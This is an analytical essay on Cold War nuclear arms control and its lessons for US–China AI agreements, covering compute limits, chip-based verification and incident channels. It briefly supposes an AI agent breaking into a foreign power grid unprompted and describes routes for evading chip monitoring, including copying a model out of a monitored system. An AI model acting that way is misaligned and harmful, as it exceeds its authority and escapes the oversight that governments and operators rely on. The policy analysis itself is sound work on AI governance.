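The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The destroyed missiles included the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II, which could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. Removing the Pershing II gave Soviet leaders more time to judge a warning.

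The two START treaties covered long-range weapons. The figures below are for each side and come from the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* and *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*.

| | START I (1991) | START II (1993) |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Warheads | 6,000, by the treaty's counting rules | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| Heavy land-based missiles | 154, with 1,540 warheads | None |
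| Several warheads on one land-based missile | Allowed | Banned |
| In force | 1994 to 2009 | Never |

The limit on heavy missiles mattered most for crisis stability. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each, enough to aim two warheads at each of 1,540 silos, and the United States had about 1,000. The 154 missiles that START I allowed could target 770 silos with two warheads each. Other Soviet missiles could have attacked the rest, so START I reduced the threat to the silos without removing it.

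START I also counted bomber weapons at a discount. A bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it held. An American bomber could carry 20 long-range cruise missiles and count as ten warheads, so 150 such bombers could carry 3,000 weapons but count as only 1,500 toward the treaty's limit. Bombers take hours to arrive and can turn back, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. The discount gave both sides a reason to keep bombers instead of missiles.

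In a joint statement in June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to seek cuts that would remove the incentives for a first strike, put fewer warheads on each missile and favour "highly survivable systems" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). Kent and the Scowcroft Commission had been recommending this for years. The two presidents also promised measures against a war that began by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough".

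Some of the fastest cuts needed no treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would reduce its forces unilaterally and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. The next day his defence secretary took 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts*, 1991). Gorbachev responded within eight days. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2018) writes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the country's largest reduction ever in so short a time.

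Taking bombers off alert slightly reduced stability by Kent's method, because a parked bomber is easier to destroy. But it also made accidents less likely, and the United States had so many warheads at sea that its ability to retaliate depended little on the bombers.

START II would have done the most for crisis stability. Bush called MIRVs "the most destabilizing strategic weapons" in 1992, and the treaty would have removed them from land-based missiles. The United States ratified it in 1996. Russia followed in 2000, on the condition that the United States also approve a set of agreements about the ABM Treaty, but Congress never voted on the whole package. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia dropped START II the next day. A new treaty, signed in May 2002, required each side to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 but left out the ban on land-based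 MIRVs, which would have done the most to discourage a first strike.

### How each side checked the other

Satellite photographs can show a silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. The START I negotiators therefore agreed on counting rules. They assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, usually the most that its owner had tested on it, and multiplied that number by the number of missiles.

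Every six months, the two sides exchanged full lists of their missiles, bombers and bases, and they reported changes in between. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or encrypt the data that its own missiles broadcast during test flights. Mobile missiles, which satellites could easily lose track of, carried individual tags. Inspectors checked the lists, sometimes at short notice. In the first seven years, the United States carried out 335 inspections and Russia 243.

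The lists made the inspections much more powerful. A single unlisted missile would prove a violation, so inspectors did not have to count the whole Soviet force. If a country hides missiles at 5 of its 100 bases and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have about a two in three chance of visiting at least one of the five.

Inspectors also watched the factories. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans lived outside the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside one at Magna, Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile.

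A determined government could still cheat. The United States says that Russia built a banned cruise missile by combining two kinds of legal test: long-range flights from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and flights of less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Russia denied breaking the treaty and accused the United States of violating it. The United States first made the charge publicly in 2014, thirteen years after the right to inspect ended, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

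### Centres and notifications

Some agreements of the period required each side to tell the other what it was doing, without limiting anything. In 1987 the two governments set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, one in each capital, with a secure line that staff monitor day and night. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces the idea to a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. In practice, the centres mostly pass on the messages that treaties require.

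From 1988 each side gave at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile test and named the launch and impact areas. From 1990 they also gave 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. An officer who already knows about a test has much less reason to mistake the launch for an attack.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two incidents. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces and used the centres to tell Moscow that this was not directed at Russia. In January 1995 Norway told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the warning system. President Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear launch. Norway had not sent its notice through the Russian centre, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that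 using the centre would have prevented the scare. They admit that nobody can prove the centres have prevented a war.

The 1988 agreement has outlasted most of the treaties. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement still operates despite the war in Ukraine. It also finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail.

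### What the agreements prove

Schelling argued in "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1985) that the last real success had been the ABM Treaty of 1972. Since then, negotiators had shifted from "the character of weapons to their numbers", and he called most of their proposals "mostly mindless". They argued over totals while both sides built faster, more accurate missiles that each carried more warheads. Schelling wanted them to promote weapons that were "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption", even if that meant having more of them. A few years later, RAND calculated that cuts alone did little for stability, which supported his view.

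Nunn and two other senators had already tried to write this into the rules. In September 1983 they sent Scowcroft a proposal for a "build-down", now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (1983). Each side could choose its own forces, but it would have to destroy old warheads whenever it added new ones. The number would depend on the weapon, and a new warhead on a MIRVed land-based missile might require destroying three old ones. The senators thought that arms control would fail as long as each side tried to dictate what the other built. The START treaties used fixed limits instead, although they undercounted bomber weapons for similar reasons.

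The agreements of the next eight years addressed part of Schelling's complaint. The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missile, and the 1990 statement closely matched his article's argument. But the collapse of START II supports him. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, revisited the article in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). He agreed that the pursuit of counterforce had done the damage, but thought weapon numbers still mattered because they show where a rivalry is heading and help sustain the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

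Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks Schelling misjudged the governments' aims. In this account, the superpowers used arms control in the 1960s and early 1970s mainly to settle the question of Germany and to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If so, an agreement can succeed without making a first strike harder. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, because Washington and Beijing may find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous models away from terrorists than on limiting each other.

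Gray rejected arms control altogether in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He described a paradox in which the more two states are inclined to fight, the less interest they have in agreements that would restrain them, while friendly states can agree easily but hardly need to. NIPP (2026), citing Gray, adds that governments become so attached to the arms control process that they are reluctant to act when the other side cheats.

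The dates fit Gray's argument quite well. Washington and Moscow signed the INF Treaty after Gorbachev took power and START I five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and most of the treaties broke down as relations with Russia got worse. But the 1988 launch agreement has survived bad relations, and the two governments agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 1972, during the Vietnam War.

A better reply to Gray is that an agreement made when relations are good can still matter when they are bad. Russia and the United States finished their START I cuts in 2001. Either could have rebuilt its missiles when relations soured, but doing so would have taken years and the other side would have seen it. The Arms Control Association credits START I with the predictability that made deep cuts possible. Gray's paradox is a bigger problem for AI, because a government that destroys a trained model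 may have kept a copy.

### A limit on large training runs

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train a model unless the other consented. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second does about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a training run at the limit would need about 29,000 chips for that long. The chips and their cooling would use something like 40 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide.

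Nobody can count a chip's operations from outside the building. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to count them from inside the chip. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant casing with a second, smaller processor that could certify what the main chip had done, for example that it had taken no part in a run above the limit.

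The negotiators would also have to define a training run. A developer could train a model in ten stages of 10²⁵ operations, each starting where the last one stopped, and stay under the limit in each one. The limit would therefore have to apply to the total computation used to train a model, and the record of that total would have to move with the model from one data centre to the next.

Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that keeps a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Staff from each bloc would be present at the factories, much as inspectors were at Votkinsk. The registered chips would resemble the missiles tagged under START, but there would be millions of them, and one person could carry several in a bag.

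Deciding who designs the small processor is harder. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the American company Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied building any. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the processor together and justify each choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed.

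They also consider chips that would block forbidden work, but these could create a new danger in a crisis. If one bloc found a flaw that let it shut down the other's chips, and the other's armed forces depended on them, it would have a reason to use the flaw first. A device that only reports what the chip has done is less useful for enforcement, but safer in this respect.

A government could cheat by altering chips at the factory, tampering with them later, building a secret factory, or keeping a stockpile of older chips that lack the device. To detect alterations at the factory, Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished chips, chosen at random. This would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and would almost certainly catch a batch of 29,000. Sampling would not help with older chips, which governments would have to declare. A large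 undeclared stockpile is probably the scheme's biggest weakness, and the main defence against it would be spying.

Kent found that hidden missiles could make a crisis safer, but cheating on an AI agreement has no such benefit, because each side fears that the other will secretly pull ahead. Even a small violation can matter, since one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the monitored system, as Aarne and Petrie note.

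**What secrets would inspectors see?** Under START, the inspected country could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The small processor is likewise meant to confirm that a developer kept the rule without revealing the model. But the register would still list every large data centre, including those that armed forces use, and an attacker could use it to choose targets.

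Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of monitoring weapons closely enough to prove compliance without making their owner easier to attack. The weaker side usually has more to lose from openness. According to Alberque and colleagues, China has resisted a launch-notification agreement with the United States partly because it fears helping American intelligence.

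### When the same model needs fewer chips

A limit on computing power gets weaker as training gets more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods improve efficiency about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the agreement began would need about a sixth as many a year later. The last column shows the chance that inspectors who take apart one chip in a thousand would catch a cheat who alters just enough chips to train that model in 100 days.

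| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | Chips needed | Chance of catching the altered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 99% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 55% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 13% |

After three years the project would fit in an office building, and its power use would not stand out. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 130 chips, inspectors would have to take apart about one chip in every 60. Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but it would then cover the work of universities and small companies, and governments would need many more inspectors.

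The limit of 10²⁶ is also less strict than it sounds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the models the company released that year had used less than that, including some that were ahead of all earlier models.

A limit on the size of training runs could still slow AI down. If better methods multiply what a training run can achieve by six each year, and larger runs would multiply it by another four, progress would be 24-fold a year without the limit and sixfold with it. Kaplan also thinks computing may still be the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods. A limit on each country's total computing might therefore slow the improvement in methods too, although it would restrict ordinary uses of AI much more than a limit on training runs would.

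Governments could instead limit what models can do, and test whether they comply. That would avoid the problem of efficiency, but it would work only for models that developers submit for testing, and a government with a secret project would not submit its model.

Governments would also have less time to react than they had with missiles. The United States left the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of breaking it, while the training run in this example takes 100 days. Inspectors would have to find a violation, and governments would have to respond, within weeks.

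### Where diplomacy stands

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it promised to keep to the limits, and President Putin later offered to observe the limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never replied.

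President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026). In *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, welcomed the idea of a new treaty but argued for keeping the old limits for a year. Her case seems stronger, because keeping the limits would not have stopped anyone from also negotiating with China.

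The main agreement on nuclear AI dates from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xi visited the White House in September 2026. In its account of the meeting, China affirmed that people must keep control of AI. The United States, in its account, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Lonergan does not consider these results arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement.

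During the same visit, Trump called for arms talks among the United States, Russia and China, and the Kremlin's spokesman said talks with Washington were "long overdue". In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Their leaders then met in Shenzhen. According to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

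Slovic and Lin worry about AI that shapes what leaders see, and a promise about the decision to launch would not cover it. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, quoted the commander of American nuclear forces in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander had said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission of analysing data.

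Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI in nuclear forces than about most other agreements on nuclear weapons or AI. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so a rule made now might stay relevant for years. Companies also publish some of the standards they use to test AI, and governments could refer to those without revealing military secrets. These are good reasons to start with how armed forces use AI, but they do not help with limits on training, where change is much faster.

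In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

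If American companies waited 90 days at each step and Chinese ones did not, the three-month lead that Raschka estimated could disappear after the first step. A government worried about this would want to know whether its rival was waiting too, which brings back the problems of inspection.

### An incidents agreement or a binding limit?

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is a promising model for an AI agreement that would be easier to reach than limits like those on missiles. Soviet and American ships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low past the American aircraft carrier *Essex*. The negotiators agreed to forbid certain behaviour, use special signals, give advance notice of dangerous activities, set up a direct channel between the navies and meet yearly to review what had gone wrong. The formal talks took less than seven months.

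Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It might require uncrewed ships and aircraft to keep a minimum distance from the other side's crewed ones and to signal that nobody is aboard. If an operator lost control of a drone, the owner would have to say so at once. The yearly meeting could deal with faults neither side had foreseen, which matters when machines interact in ways their designers never tested.

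The new channel between Washington and Beijing could do the same for software. If a company's AI agent broke into a foreign power grid without being told to, the victim might take this for the start of an attack. An early message would give the victim a reason to wait, as the American message did in 2001. But the channel only helps if someone answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

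These commitments also differ in how easily the other side could tell that somebody had broken them.

| Commitment | What a breach would be | How the other side would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice of missile tests | An unannounced launch | From its own satellites and radars, within minutes |
| Keep drones away from crewed ships | A drone that comes too close | From its own crews, at the time |
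| Limit training runs | A hidden data centre or altered chips | From inspections or spies, perhaps months later |
| Keep people in control of nuclear use | Software that can launch by itself, or an officer who approves whatever it recommends | Probably not at all |

The first two need no inspectors, which helps explain why agreements of this kind have lasted, and they are the best place to start. The promise of human control is worth having because it gives officials in each country an argument against automating a launch, but no government should rely on its rival to keep that promise.

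An incidents agreement could prevent a collision at sea from becoming a war, but it would not slow a race to build dominant AI or reassure a government that feared its rival was months from superintelligence. Only a limit that both sides could check would ease that fear, and it would take years to prepare.

Governments could begin with a register of chips and data centres and leave a limit for later. START's exchange of weapons lists was useful in itself because it showed each side what the other had and what it planned. A register would do the same for AI, and would give inspectors something to check if governments later agreed on a limit. It would be much less useful if governments waited to create it until a dangerous model needed only a few hundred chips.
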